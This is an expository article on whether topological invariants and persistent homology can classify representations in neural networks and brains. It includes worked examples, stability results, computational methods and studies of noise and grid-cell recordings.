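# Can topological invariants or conserved quantities classify representations in neural networks and brains?

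## What would it mean to classify a thought by an invariant?

A brain or an artificial neural network responds to an input with activity across many neurons. Researchers often treat that activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the responses to many inputs form a shape. For example, the activity of the neurons that track which way an animal is facing forms a ring. Some researchers hope to classify what a system represents by features of these shapes that stay the same under a change of coordinates, especially the number of holes. A related approach, borrowed from physics, is to look for quantities that stay constant while a system runs.

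"Thought" here means a representational state, which is what a system represents at one moment. It does not imply consciousness, and three neurons are enough to have such a state.

### Activity as a shape

Suppose three neurons respond to the direction of an animal's head, with preferred directions of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each fires 20 times a second when the animal faces that neuron's preferred direction and does not fire when the animal faces the opposite way. If the rate follows a cosine, 10 + 10 cos(heading − preferred direction), then a heading of 0 degrees gives the rates (20, 5, 5), a heading of 60 degrees gives (15, 15, 0), and a heading of 120 degrees gives (5, 20, 5).

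Each of these lists is an activity vector, which gives the firing rates of a set of neurons at one moment and can be read as the coordinates of a point. The three rates always add up to 30, so every vector lies in the same plane. Every vector is also about 12.2 units from the point (10, 10, 10) in that plane, so the vectors form a circle. This circle is the system's representation of heading, meaning the set of all activity vectors it produces across the possible headings.

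An experimenter records only a finite sample of activity vectors, called a point cloud, scattered on or near the circle. The circle is a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, as a short arc looks like a straight line. Spheres and tori (the surfaces of doughnuts) are also manifolds. With a thousand neurons, the circle would lie in a thousand-dimensional space but would still be a ring.

The example also shows a limit of counting holes. A single activity vector is a point, and all points are topologically the same. The ring as a whole shows that the system represents something circular, but identifying the heading requires the vector's position on the ring. Counting holes therefore classifies whole representations, and it classifies a momentary state only by the shape that state belongs to.

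### When two representations count as the same

Any classification needs a rule for which objects count as the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network's representation as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Two tables are equivalent if some transformation in a chosen group turns one into the other. The right group depends on the case. For example, treating rotated copies as equivalent makes no sense for word representations in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

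The strictest rule that matters here allows only rotations and reflections. These preserve all distances and angles between activity vectors, so the ring of headings stays a circle of the same size. The rule also covers renumbering the neurons, which is useful because the numbering is usually arbitrary.

A looser rule allows any invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions more than others as long as it flattens none. One such map doubles the first neuron's rates, turning the circle into an ellipse. The argument for this rule is that the next layer can compensate. A typical layer multiplies the activity vector by a matrix of weights, so if a linear map A changes the activity, multiplying the weights by the inverse of A restores the original output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this argument but reject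 the rule. They prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation whose vectors are linearly independent. For example, the vectors for headings of 0, 120 and 240 degrees are linearly independent, so an invertible linear map can carry them to any other three linearly independent vectors. Stretching also affects training, because gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most.

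A homeomorphism is a still looser kind of map. It is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so it can stretch and bend a shape but cannot tear it or glue parts together. Under this rule, the ring is the same as an ellipse, a crumpled loop or even a knotted one, but differs from a line segment, because opening a ring into a segment means cutting it. The objection about too few inputs is stronger here. A point cloud, taken literally, is a finite set of disconnected points, as Curto and Sanderson note in *Topological Neuroscience* (2025), and every set of a hundred isolated points is homeomorphic to every other. Topology becomes informative about data only after someone has inferred the continuous shape behind the points, using a method called persistent homology.

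All of these rules compare static sets of points. Systems can also be compared by how their activity changes over time. Let f take each state of one system to its next state, and let g do the same for another system. The two systems are topologically conjugate if some homeomorphism h from the first system's states to the second's satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x. In other words, running the first system for a step and then relabelling its state with h gives the same result as relabelling first and then running the second system for a step. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) defines "same computation" as topological conjugacy.

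Neither conjugacy nor matching geometry implies the other. If activity advances by 10 degrees per step on one ring and by 20 degrees per step on an identical ring, then after 18 steps every state on the second ring is back where it started, but no state on the first is. Relabelling states cannot change how many steps they take to return, so the two systems are not conjugate even though their shapes are identical. If the first ring is instead deformed into an irregular loop and each state still leads to the same next state, the new system is conjugate to the original, although the distances between states have changed. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) makes the second point in general form, and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a method for detecting both kinds of mismatch.

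A method's test may not match the rule it claims to apply. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) fits a linear model to measurements of each system over time and tests whether a rotation aligns the two models. Godara and colleagues show that such an alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. They took ten versions of the logistic map, a simple one-variable system given by kx(1 − x), with k between 2 and 4, and distorted each with a known smooth relabelling, so that every copy was conjugate to its original. DSA failed to identify the pairs. Their own method, which considers only alignments that some relabelling could produce, succeeded, but they had given it a family of relabellings that contained the right one.

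### Invariants, complete and incomplete

An invariant is a quantity that has the same value for any two objects that the chosen rule counts as equivalent. The radius of the ring is an invariant under rotation, but not under linear maps in general. Two objects with different values are therefore not equivalent, but objects with the same value are guaranteed to be equivalent only if the invariant is complete, which means that only equivalent objects share a value.

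The classification of closed surfaces, known since the 1860s, is the model of a successful classification by invariants. A closed surface is a two-dimensional manifold of finite extent with no edge, taken here to be in one piece. Its orientability and its number of handles determine it up to homeomorphism. A surface is orientable if a small clockwise arrow that slides along it and returns to its starting place is always still clockwise. The sphere and the torus are orientable, but the Klein bottle, a closed relative of the one-sided Möbius strip, is not, because some routes reverse the arrow. A sphere has no handles, a torus has one, and each added handle gives a new surface. For non-orientable surfaces, mathematicians instead count crosscaps, places where a Möbius strip replaces a disc. No such list exists for shapes in general. Andrei Markov proved in 1958 that no algorithm can decide,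 for every pair of four-dimensional manifolds, whether they are homeomorphic.

People who work with data use coarser invariants, mainly the Betti numbers, which count independent holes by dimension. β₀ counts separate pieces, β₁ counts unfilled loops, and β₂ counts enclosed cavities. Four shapes serve as reference points.

- A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). It is one piece. Any loop on it is the rim of a patch of disc, so no loop counts as a hole, and a flat sheet encloses nothing.
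- A circle has (1, 1, 0). It is one piece, and the trip around it is a loop with no surface to fill it. A curve cannot wall off a cavity.
- A sphere, meaning the skin of a ball without its inside, has (1, 0, 1). Every loop on it, the equator included, is the rim of a cap. The skin as a whole surrounds one cavity.
- A torus has (1, 2, 1). One loop runs the long way around the ring and another runs around the tube. Neither bounds a patch of the surface, neither can slide into the other, and every other loop is a combination of the two. The hollow inside the tube is the single cavity.

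Nobody can count by eye in a thousand dimensions, but the count reduces to linear algebra. As Curto and Sanderson explain, one builds the shape out of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives, and writes down boundary maps ∂ₖ, each of which sends a k-dimensional piece to its boundary. Then

βₖ = nullity ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁,

the number of independent cycles minus the number of independent ones that something fills. Take a hollow triangle with corners a, b and c. The boundary of the edge from a to b is b − a, so the round trip has boundary (b − a) + (c − b) + (a − c) = 0, which makes it a cycle. Nothing fills it, so β₁ = 1 − 0 = 1, as for a circle. Add the interior of the triangle and β₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, as for a disc.

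For closed surfaces, the Betti numbers computed with real coefficients are complete. β₂ is 1 exactly when the surface is orientable, and β₁ then equals twice the number of handles. The Betti numbers are not complete for spaces in general. A cylinder and a circle both have (1, 1, 0), though one is a surface and the other a curve, because squashing the cylinder onto the circle neither opens nor closes a hole. The three neurons can produce this case. If alertness multiplies all three rates by a factor between 1 and 2, the ring widens into a band and the system represents alertness as well as heading, but its Betti numbers stay the same.

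### Constant in time

A conserved quantity is a function of a system's state that stays constant as the system evolves. The angle and speed of a frictionless pendulum change from moment to moment, but its total energy, kinetic plus potential, stays at the value set by the first push. Energy can also be used to classify the pendulum's motion. A pendulum on a rigid rod swings back and forth if its energy is below a certain value, and goes over the top and keeps rotating if its energy is above it.

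A Betti number is constant in a different sense, because it describes a whole shape and stays the same when the shape is deformed. Energy describes a single state and stays the same over time, though neighbouring states can have different energies. A conserved quantity can classify states only if its value differs between them. The summed rate of the three neurons is 30 at every heading, so it stays constant as the animal turns but cannot distinguish one heading from another.

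As a neural network trains, some combinations of its weights may stay constant while the weights themselves change. Once the weights are fixed, some function of the network's activity may stay constant while the activity changes from moment to moment. Both of these conserved quantities are separate from the shape that the activity forms, and finding any one of the three is not evidence for the others.

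### Where the proposal comes from

John Wentworth's essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* makes the most general argument for using topology to interpret trained networks. If we rewrite a layer's activity in new coordinates, using any smooth reversible map, and undo the map when computing the next layer, the network behaves exactly as before. Wentworth argues that its interpretation should also stay the same, so methods should assign meaning only to structure present in every coordinate system.

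He then works out how much structure is left. Near a single point, a layer acts approximately as a matrix, and a suitable choice of coordinates turns that matrix into any other of the same size and rank. Only the rank survives, which is the number of independent directions the layer passes on. A layer with 512 neurons might pass on only 22 independent numbers. More structure survives farther from the point. For example, if a function sends three of its five inputs to one output and two to another, no relabelling can turn it into a function that splits its inputs four and one. When activity is continuous, the sizes of these groups no longer help, because a smooth map can stretch a short interval into an infinite line. Topology studies the structure that survives such maps, including the shapes of the groups. The inputs that share an output may form a line, a circle, or two circles and a line.

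Wentworth guessed that low-dimensional summaries would unlock a bit less than half of interpretability and that topology would add "a nonzero but small chunk". He thought a working theory would need sparsity, but sparsity can't distinguish between representations if any change of coordinates is allowed, because some coordinates always make a layer's functions sparse. The premise that coordinates are arbitrary is also open to dispute, since common activation functions single out individual neurons. His shapes are sets of inputs that a layer merges, whereas most experiments measure the shape formed by the activity itself.

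Neuroscientists had a more practical motive, because they often do not know what the neurons they record respond to. Place cells, for example, are neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular region of its environment. Curto and Sanderson recount that in 2008 Carina Curto and Vladimir Itskov showed how to infer the shape of the environment from the activity of these cells without knowing the regions. Cells whose regions overlap tend to fire together, so the firing record reveals which regions overlap, and under suitable conditions the pattern of overlaps determines the holes in the environment. An obstacle that the animal must walk around appears as a loop. In the same year Singh and colleagues applied persistent homology to activity in the visual cortex, and later work found a torus in the activity of grid cells, which also encode position. *Learning Coherent Representations*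 (2026) draws inspiration from the local receptive fields of such cells and aims to make artificial networks easier to interpret.

Detecting a shape without knowing the stimulus doesn't tell us what the shape represents. A ring might represent heading, the time of day or the phase of a stride. *Interpreting the Shape of Neural Activity* (ICERM, 2023) treats it as a separate problem to link a detected shape to something already understood, such as behaviour or a better-known brain area.

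The broadest claim for artificial networks, that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", comes from *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The paper compares neural networks to ordinary software, where nobody could fully explain how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing how it stores them. It traces the shapes to the training data. January occurs in contexts similar to those of December and February, so a language model that captures this regularity arranges the months in a loop.

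Goodfire's main demonstration uses a model that predicts the next video frame of a simulated car in a valley. The activity vectors for different car positions lie along a curve. Goodfire fitted this curve and then steered the model, which means changing its internal activity directly to see how the output changes. Moving the activity along the curve made the predicted car roll smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled frames or made the car jump to an unrelated position.

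This is good evidence that the curve matters to how the model works, but a classification by holes can't detect the bend, which determined whether steering succeeded. The car's range of positions has two ends, so the curve is a bent line segment. It is homeomorphic to a straight segment, and both have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). Rotations and invertible linear maps, unlike homeomorphisms in general, preserve the difference between a straight line and a curved one.

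## How does persistent homology find holes in neural activity?

A recording of neural activity gives isolated points, which have no loops or cavities by themselves. Persistent homology joins points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, counts the holes in the resulting shape, and tracks each hole as the distance grows. A hole that lasts over a wide range of distances may belong to the underlying representation, while one that closes almost as soon as it appears is more likely to reflect where the samples happened to fall.

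### Joining nearby points

The only input to persistent homology is a table of distances between points. Typically, an experimenter cuts the recording into short time bins, represents the activity in each bin as a vector, and measures the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors. In the three-neuron example, the vectors for headings of 0 and 60 degrees are (20, 5, 5) and (15, 15, 0), which are √(5² + 10² + 5²) ≈ 12.2 apart.

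Other measures of dissimilarity also work, as long as they are symmetric. Curto and Sanderson describe an analysis in which each point is a neuron instead of a moment, and the pairs with the most strongly correlated activity join first. A loop in that analysis therefore consists of neurons rather than activity vectors.

Next, we fix a scale t and join every pair of points at most t apart. We fill in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to each other, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger groups. The points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called simplices, and together they form the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t. (Some authors grow a ball of radius r around each point and join two points when their balls meet, so their r is half of t.) The complex is a list of which groups of points are joined, so it need not fit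 inside the original space. For example, four points in a plane can give a solid tetrahedron.

Raising t adds simplices and never removes any, so each complex contains the one before it. This makes it possible to recognize the same hole at different scales.

### A square by hand

Let a, b, c and d be the corners, in order, of a square with side 1. Below scale 1 the points are separate. At scale 1 the four sides appear, with boundaries b − a, c − b, d − c and a − d. These add up to zero, but any three are independent, so ∂₁ has rank 3 and nullity 1. This gives β₀ = 4 − 3 = 1 and β₁ = 1 − 0 = 1, which means there is one piece with one loop.

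At scale √2 the two diagonals enter, which adds all four triangles and the tetrahedron. With six edges, ∂₁ has nullity 3. The boundaries of the triangles have rank 3, so β₁ = 3 − 3 = 0 and the loop is gone. The four triangles alone would enclose a cavity, but the solid tetrahedron fills it at the same scale.

Counting loops separately at each scale does not show whether a loop at one scale persists to the next. If β₁ equals 1 at every scale, there may be one lasting loop or a series of brief ones. The standard algorithm, which *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes in detail, uses a single matrix to distinguish these cases.

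1. List all simplices in order of entry, putting points before edges and edges before triangles when they enter together.
2. Write the boundary of each simplex as a column. The simplest arithmetic to use is the one in which 1 + 1 = 0, because signs then disappear.
3. Go through the columns from left to right. If a column's last entry is also the last entry of an earlier column, add the earlier column to cancel it. Repeat until the last entry is new or the column is empty.
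4. An empty column means that the simplex has created a hole, counting a new separate piece as a hole of dimension zero. A column with last entry s means that the simplex has ended the hole that s created.

For the square, the columns of the edges ab, bc and cd are a + b, b + c and c + d. Their last entries are b, c and d, so these edges end the separate pieces that b, c and d began. The fourth edge, da, has column a + d. Adding the column of cd gives a + c, adding that of bc gives a + b, and adding that of ab gives zero, so da creates a loop at scale 1.

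At √2, the diagonal ac creates another loop, and the triangle abc ends it at once. The column of the triangle acd is cd + da + ac. Its last entry, ac, is already the last entry of abc's column, so the algorithm adds that column and gets ab + bc + cd + da. The last entry is now da, so acd ends the loop that da created. Every other feature that appears at √2 also disappears there.

The barcode records these lifetimes as bars. One component bar never ends, because one piece always remains. Three component bars run from 0 to 1, and one loop bar runs from 1 to √2 ≈ 1.41.

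### What a barcode is an invariant of

Bauer gives the example of a rectangle with sides 3 and 4. The short sides enter at distance 3, the long sides complete the loop at 4, and the diagonals fill it at 5. In a rectangle with sides 1 and 10, the loop appears at 10 and is filled at √101 ≈ 10.05, so its bar has almost no length. An invertible linear map can turn either rectangle into the other. The number of holes in the underlying shape is a topological invariant, but the barcode is not, because it stays the same only under changes that preserve distances. If one very active neuron stretches a ring of activity into a thin ellipse, the ring still has its hole, but the loop's bar becomes short compared with the size of the shape.

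An analyst can number the joins first, second, third and so on, and measure bars in those steps instead of in distances. Curto and Sanderson point out that any transformation of the distance table that preserves the order of its entries then leaves the barcode unchanged. They consider this useful for neural data, which often contain unknown nonlinearities of that kind.

A barcode is also an incomplete invariant of point clouds, because clouds with different pairwise distances can have the same barcode. For example, three points spaced 1 apart on a straight line give one component bar that never ends and two that end at 1, and so do three corners of a unit square. Neither set gives a loop bar, because the third edge enters at the same time as the triangle that fills the loop.

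### A hexagon and its false cavity

At headings of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, the three-neuron system's activity vectors form a regular hexagon with side 12.2, which we can rescale to 1. Neighbouring corners are then 1 apart, corners two steps apart are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, and opposite corners are 2 apart.

At scale 1 the hexagon's six sides enter. Five component bars end and a loop appears, as it should for a representation of heading. At √3 six more edges enter, joining every pair of corners except the three opposite pairs. A triangle enters if it contains no opposite pair, so it must have one corner from each of the three pairs, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triangles. No tetrahedron enters, because any four corners include an opposite pair. The six points, twelve edges and eight triangles form the surface of an octahedron, which is topologically a sphere.

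At scale √3, the six points are connected, so ∂₁ has rank 5 and, with 12 edges, nullity 12 − 5 = 7. The eight triangles form a closed surface, so their boundaries satisfy one linear relation, and ∂₂ has rank 7 and nullity 1. Hence β₁ = 7 − 7 = 0 and β₂ = 1 − 0 = 1, which means the loop has been filled in and a cavity has formed. At scale 2, the opposite corners join, the six points form a solid simplex, and the cavity is filled in. The barcode has a loop bar from 1 to √3 and a cavity bar from √3 to 2.

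The cavity comes from the rule for filling in simplices, which uses only the distances between pairs of points. Neither the six points, which lie in a plane, nor the circle they came from surrounds a cavity. *Vietoris-Rips complexes of torus grids* (2025) explains that if each of 2n points is joined to every other point except its opposite, the result is topologically a sphere of dimension n − 1. The square's four points therefore give a circle, the hexagon's six give an ordinary sphere, and eight points give a three-dimensional sphere.

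Denser sampling does not remove the problem of false holes. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, worked out the complex of an entire circle at every scale, measuring distance along a circumference of length 1. Up to scale 1/3, the complex has the holes of a circle. Between 1/3 and 2/5 it has those of a three-dimensional sphere, then those of a five-dimensional one, and so on through the odd dimensions until no holes are left. An analysis that computes holes only up to cavities would miss these higher-dimensional false holes, but other simple shapes produce false cavities. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) proves that arbitrarily dense samples from the outline of a regular polygon can give almost any number of spheres of the same even dimension. It also shows that the result can depend heavily on whether one measures distance straight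 across the polygon or along its outline.

Adamaszek and Adams cite theorems by Jean-Claude Hausmann and Janko Latschev, which together imply that a dense enough sample of a closed manifold, at a small enough scale, gives a complex with the same holes as the manifold. How small the scale must be depends on the manifold, which experimenters don't know, so they compute the complex at all scales and look for long bars.

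For points sampled from a circle, the loop's bar starts when the scale exceeds the widest gap between neighbouring points, provided that gap is less than a third of the circumference. If the sample is dense, the bar ends at about a third of the circumference. If an animal seldom faces north during a recording, the missing vectors leave a gap in the ring, so the bar starts at a larger scale and is shorter.

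### How far errors can move a bar

Recorded firing rates are never exact, so the method would be of little use if small errors could change the barcode completely. A stability theorem rules this out. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove it in the form

d_B(barcode of X, barcode of Y) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y).

The right-hand side contains the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between two shapes or point clouds, X and Y. This is half the largest difference between a distance in X and the corresponding distance in Y, when their points are matched to make that difference as small as possible. The left-hand side is the bottleneck distance between their barcodes. This is the largest shift of any endpoint when bars of the same dimension are matched to make that shift as small as possible. A bar may also go unmatched, which counts as a shift of half its length.

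Suppose that noise moves every activity vector by at most ε. The distance between two vectors then changes by at most 2ε, because both may move, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the original and noisy data is at most ε. The ends of matched bars therefore move by at most 2ε. A bar of length up to 4ε may vanish, since its start can rise by 2ε while its end falls by 2ε, but every longer bar has a counterpart after the noise. New bars can also appear, but none longer than 4ε.

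In the unit square, the loop's bar has length 0.41, so the loop is certain to survive if no corner moves by more than 0.10. The hexagon's false cavity has a bar of length 0.27 and is certain to survive movements of up to 0.06. A false hole can therefore be stable, because stability shows only that the barcode of the data is close to the barcode of the shape, and the shape's barcode may itself contain false holes.

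The theorem covers incomplete sampling as well as noise. If every point of a continuous ring lies within ε of some sampled vector, the ring and the sample are at most ε apart in the Gromov–Hausdorff sense, and their barcodes differ by at most 2ε. This bound justifies drawing conclusions about a continuous shape from a finite recording. But ε is the largest error rather than the average, so a few stray vectors are enough to make the guarantee useless.

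### Turning a loop into an angle

A loop bar doesn't show where on the loop each activity vector lies. *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009) shows how to find these positions using cohomology, a counterpart of homology that attaches numbers to simplices and yields the same barcode.

Each edge gets a number that represents the fraction of a turn made in crossing it. The numbers must add up to zero around every filled triangle, with a minus sign for any edge crossed backwards. An assignment that meets this condition is called a cocycle. A cocycle is trivial if it comes from giving each point a number and taking differences along the edges, and any other cocycle detects a loop.

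At scale 1, the hexagon has six edges and no triangles. One cocycle assigns 1 to the edge from the last corner back to the first and 0 to the other five. These values can't be the differences between numbers on the corners, because such differences add up to 0 around the hexagon and these values add up to 1. The total of 1 represents one full turn, all of it on a single edge.

The next step spreads the turn over the edges. We can assign any number to each corner and add to each edge the difference between the numbers at its two ends, and the total around the loop stays at 1. We choose the corner numbers that make the sum of the squared edge numbers as small as possible. For the hexagon, this puts 1/6 on every edge. Adding up the edge numbers from the first corner then gives 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 5/6 of a turn, which match the example's original headings of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300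 degrees.

For real data, researchers first compute the barcode, choose a long loop bar and fix a scale within it. The algorithm then finds the cocycle in arithmetic modulo a prime such as 47, because the division into bars can fail for whole numbers. Before smoothing the cocycle, it converts it to whole numbers so that every round trip adds up to a whole number of turns, which gives each point a well-defined angle.

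De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson tested the method on shapes with known coordinates. They placed 400 points on a circle of radius 1 and added a random amount between 0 and 0.4 to each coordinate. The cocycle they took at scale 0.4 reproduced the true angle very closely. At scale 0.14 they deliberately chose a cocycle with a short bar, and its coordinate wound around a small gap in the data instead of the whole circle. On a torus, the method found two coordinates that matched the original angles almost perfectly, though one ran in the opposite direction.

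A harder test used 657 images of a rotating coloured cube, each a point in a space of 120,000 dimensions. The method built one circular coordinate from 50 of the images and interpolated it to the rest. The resulting coordinate followed the order of the rotation.

This lets an experimenter decode an angle for every time bin from neural activity alone and then compare it with the animal's measured heading. The zero point and direction of rotation are arbitrary, so the experimenter has to align both with the measured heading. The spacing of the angles can also be uneven. When de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson applied the method to a knotted loop, the angles bunched together where the sampled curve was densest. The method yields coordinates only where there are loops, so it can't supply any for a sphere.

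### Mapper and zigzag persistence

Barcodes don't show how the parts of a cloud are arranged, such as whether a long branch hangs off a ring. Mapper, a method that Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced in 2007, represents the arrangement as a graph. The analyst picks a function on the points, such as the firing rate of one neuron, and covers its range with overlapping intervals. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points whose values fall in the same interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge links two clusters that share points. For the ring of headings, the intervals with the highest and lowest rates contain one cluster each, and those in between contain two, on opposite sides of the ring, so the graph is a loop. A poor choice of function, intervals or clustering method can create false branches or hide real ones.

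Zigzag persistence tests whether a hole in one data set is the same as a hole in another. If two recordings of the same neurons, made an hour apart, each give one long loop bar, the activity may still have gone around a different ring each time. Ordinary persistence cannot compare the recordings, because neither point cloud contains the other. Carlsson and Vin de Silva's zigzag version allows a sequence in which each complex either contains its neighbour or lies inside it, so the sequence can run from the first recording to the two combined and then to the second. If the rings coincide, a single bar spans all three stages. If they lie in different parts of the space, the combined data contain two loops, and each loop's bar covers only its own recording and the combined data.

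### The cost of the computation

Among n points there are up to n(n − 1)/2 edges, and the number of possible simplices with k points grows roughly as the k-th power of n. With 1,000 activity vectors, there can be 166 million triangles and 41 billion tetrahedra. Counting loops requires the triangles, which fill loops, and counting cavities requires the tetrahedra. In the worst case, the matrix reduction takes time that grows as the cube of the number of simplices. An hour of recording in 0.1-second bins gives 36,000 vectors and nearly 8 trillion possible triangles.

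One way to reduce the computation is to compute homology only in low dimensions, usually those of pieces, loops and cavities. Another is to stop at a maximum scale. Stopping once some point is joined to all the others loses no information, because from that scale on the complex is a cone over that point and has no holes. A lower limit saves more computation but leaves the end of any bar that continues past it unrecorded.

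Better algorithms have also greatly reduced the time and memory needed. Bauer's program Ripser is the most widely used, according to Curto and Sanderson. To find holes up to cavities in 192 points, the standard reduction has to process about 56 million columns, most of them for tetrahedra, while Ripser processes 1.16 million. Ripser uses cohomology, which lets it start from the low dimensions, and it skips any column that earlier results already show to be empty. It also recomputes most of the matrix when needed instead of storing it. This saves time as well as memory, because current computers do simple arithmetic faster than they fetch numbers from memory. On 192 random points from a sphere, Ripser took 0.66 seconds and 116 megabytes, while an older program, Dionysus, took 596 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes on the same desktop computer. Ripser also handled 50,000 points from a torus in about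 two minutes, with a low maximum scale. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) describes Ripser++, a later version that runs on graphics processors.

The remaining remedy is to use fewer points. A common procedure starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those chosen so far, which spreads the chosen points, called landmarks, over the whole cloud. The stability theorem implies that if every vector lies within ε of a landmark, the ends of matched bars move by at most 2ε. In one example from *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018), 50 landmarks made up 5% of the data. In another, computing the persistent cohomology of the landmarks took 0.4 seconds.

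De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson used witness complexes for the rotating cube. These complexes have only landmarks as corners, and the other points determine which landmarks are joined. They are much smaller than Vietoris–Rips complexes, but they lack the same guarantee of stability when the landmarks change. In an example from Chazal and colleagues, two landmarks at 0 and 1 on a line form a single piece. Adding one landmark just below 0 and another just above 1 splits the complex into two pieces over a wide range of scales, however close the new landmarks are to the old ones.

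## When can a detected hole be trusted?

The stability theorem guarantees that small errors shift the bars of a barcode only slightly, but the errors in a recording of many neurons are often not small. A little noise on each neuron adds up over hundreds of neurons and can hide a real hole. Methods for reducing the noise can also create or remove holes.

### Noise in many dimensions

Suppose the true activity vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 in a space of d dimensions, and every coordinate of every vector has independent noise with standard deviation σ. In each coordinate, the difference between the noise on two vectors has variance 2σ². Squared distance sums over all d coordinates, so noise raises the expected squared distance between two vectors by 2dσ².

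With d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the increase is 20. Two vectors that would coincide without noise are now about √20 ≈ 4.5 apart, although the circle is 2 across. Vectors on opposite sides are about √(4 + 20) ≈ 4.9 apart. The noise moves each vector by about σ√d ≈ 3.2, so the stability theorem guarantees only that bars longer than about 12.6 will survive. The circle's loop bar is at most √3 ≈ 1.7 long, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

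If the noise added exactly 20 to every squared distance, pairs of vectors would still join in the same order, and the loop would survive as a bar from about 4.5 to √(3 + 20) ≈ 4.8. But the increase varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about σ²√(8d) ≈ 0.9, while the squared distances at which the loop starts and ends differ by only 3. Some vectors from distant parts of the circle therefore join too early and help fill the loop. The variation grows with √d while the difference stays at 3, so the loop disappears with enough dimensions.

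To find out how soon this happens, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, sampled 1,000 points from each of several shapes, including a circle, a sphere and a torus. They placed the shapes in up to 50 dimensions and added noise with σ up to 0.35. For the circle, their score was the difference in length between the two longest loop bars, divided by the length of the longest. They set the score to zero if every bar ended before 1.25 times its starting scale.

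With straight-line distance, the score for a circle in 50 dimensions reached zero at σ ≈ 0.2. At σ = 0.25, the method found no lasting loop in about 30 or more dimensions. The formula above gives a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1 in both cases, similar to the 1,000-dimensional example, so the plain method would probably fail in that example too.

Damrich and colleagues also tried twelve other distances. Distance-to-measure, which pushes isolated points farther away to protect against outliers, failed at an even lower noise level, σ ≈ 0.15. The shortest path through a graph linking each point to its nearest neighbours helped only a little, probably because one stray link across the circle creates a shortcut.

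Spectral distances use the same graph but take every route into account. Two of them, effective resistance and diffusion distance, can be described using a walker that moves along the links at random. Effective resistance reflects how long the walker takes, on average, to get from one point to another and back, with a correction for how many links each point has. Diffusion distance compares where walkers from two starting points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. A stray link hardly changes either distance, because the walker seldom takes it. Both distances revealed the circle where straight-line distance failed. In further tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, they worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as straight-line distance before they also failed.

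The spectral distances lost their advantage on a torus with 1,000 points, where effective resistance did no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance did poorly. Denser sampling restored their lead. The scores also use the best settings for each distance, which an experimenter can't identify without already knowing the answer, though the spectral distances were not very sensitive to their settings.

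Damrich and colleagues tested the distances on six real data sets of gene activity in single cells, where the expected number of loops is known from biology. Malaria parasites, for example, go through one cycle in red blood cells and another between human and mosquito hosts. Persistent homology with an ordinary correlation distance failed to identify the two cycles, while both spectral distances found them with scores above 0.9. Spectral distances scored highest on all six data sets. In several cases with various distances, the longest bar belonged to a loop that made no biological sense, which the researchers could tell only by plotting the loop on the data.

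### How many cells are enough?

The circle in these tests has the same radius in any number of dimensions, so extra dimensions add only noise. An extra neuron that responds to the represented variable adds noise too, but it also moves the activity vectors apart. For neurons with cosine tuning to heading, the squared diameter of the ring grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the random variation in squared distances grows only with the square root of that number. Adding neurons therefore makes the ring easier to detect, unless they don't respond to heading, in which case they make it harder.

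*Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* (Kang, Xu and Morozov, 2021) measured how many neurons the method needs, mainly using simulated grid cells. A grid cell fires when the animal is at locations that form a triangular lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. The module's activity therefore repeats in two directions as the animal moves, so its activity vectors form a torus.

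The researchers simulated cells firing along 1,000 seconds of a real rat's path, which gave 5,000 vectors, and thinned these to 1,000. They sorted the loop bars by length, found the largest gap and counted the bars above it. They treated a count of two as a success. The largest-gap rule always selects at least one bar, so the count can't be zero even when there are no loops.

The method succeeded reliably with about 20 idealized grid cells. It needed about 80 when random spiking was as variable as in real cortex, and the researchers warn that real recordings may need substantially more. Extra cells could not compensate for very irregular lattices, because each new cell added more irregularity than information about the shape. The method also failed when the lattice spacing exceeded the size of the enclosure, since the rat could not visit the whole torus.

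Recordings often mix cell types, and Kang and colleagues tested several mixtures. Some contained conjunctive cells, which respond to both position and direction. The expected shape for two independent variables is a higher-dimensional torus, which has more loops.

| Cells in the mixture | Expected shape | Condition for reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells and cells without a repeating pattern | Torus | Fewer than two other cells per grid cell |
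| Grid cells and head-direction cells | Three-dimensional torus | Neither type greatly outnumbers the other |
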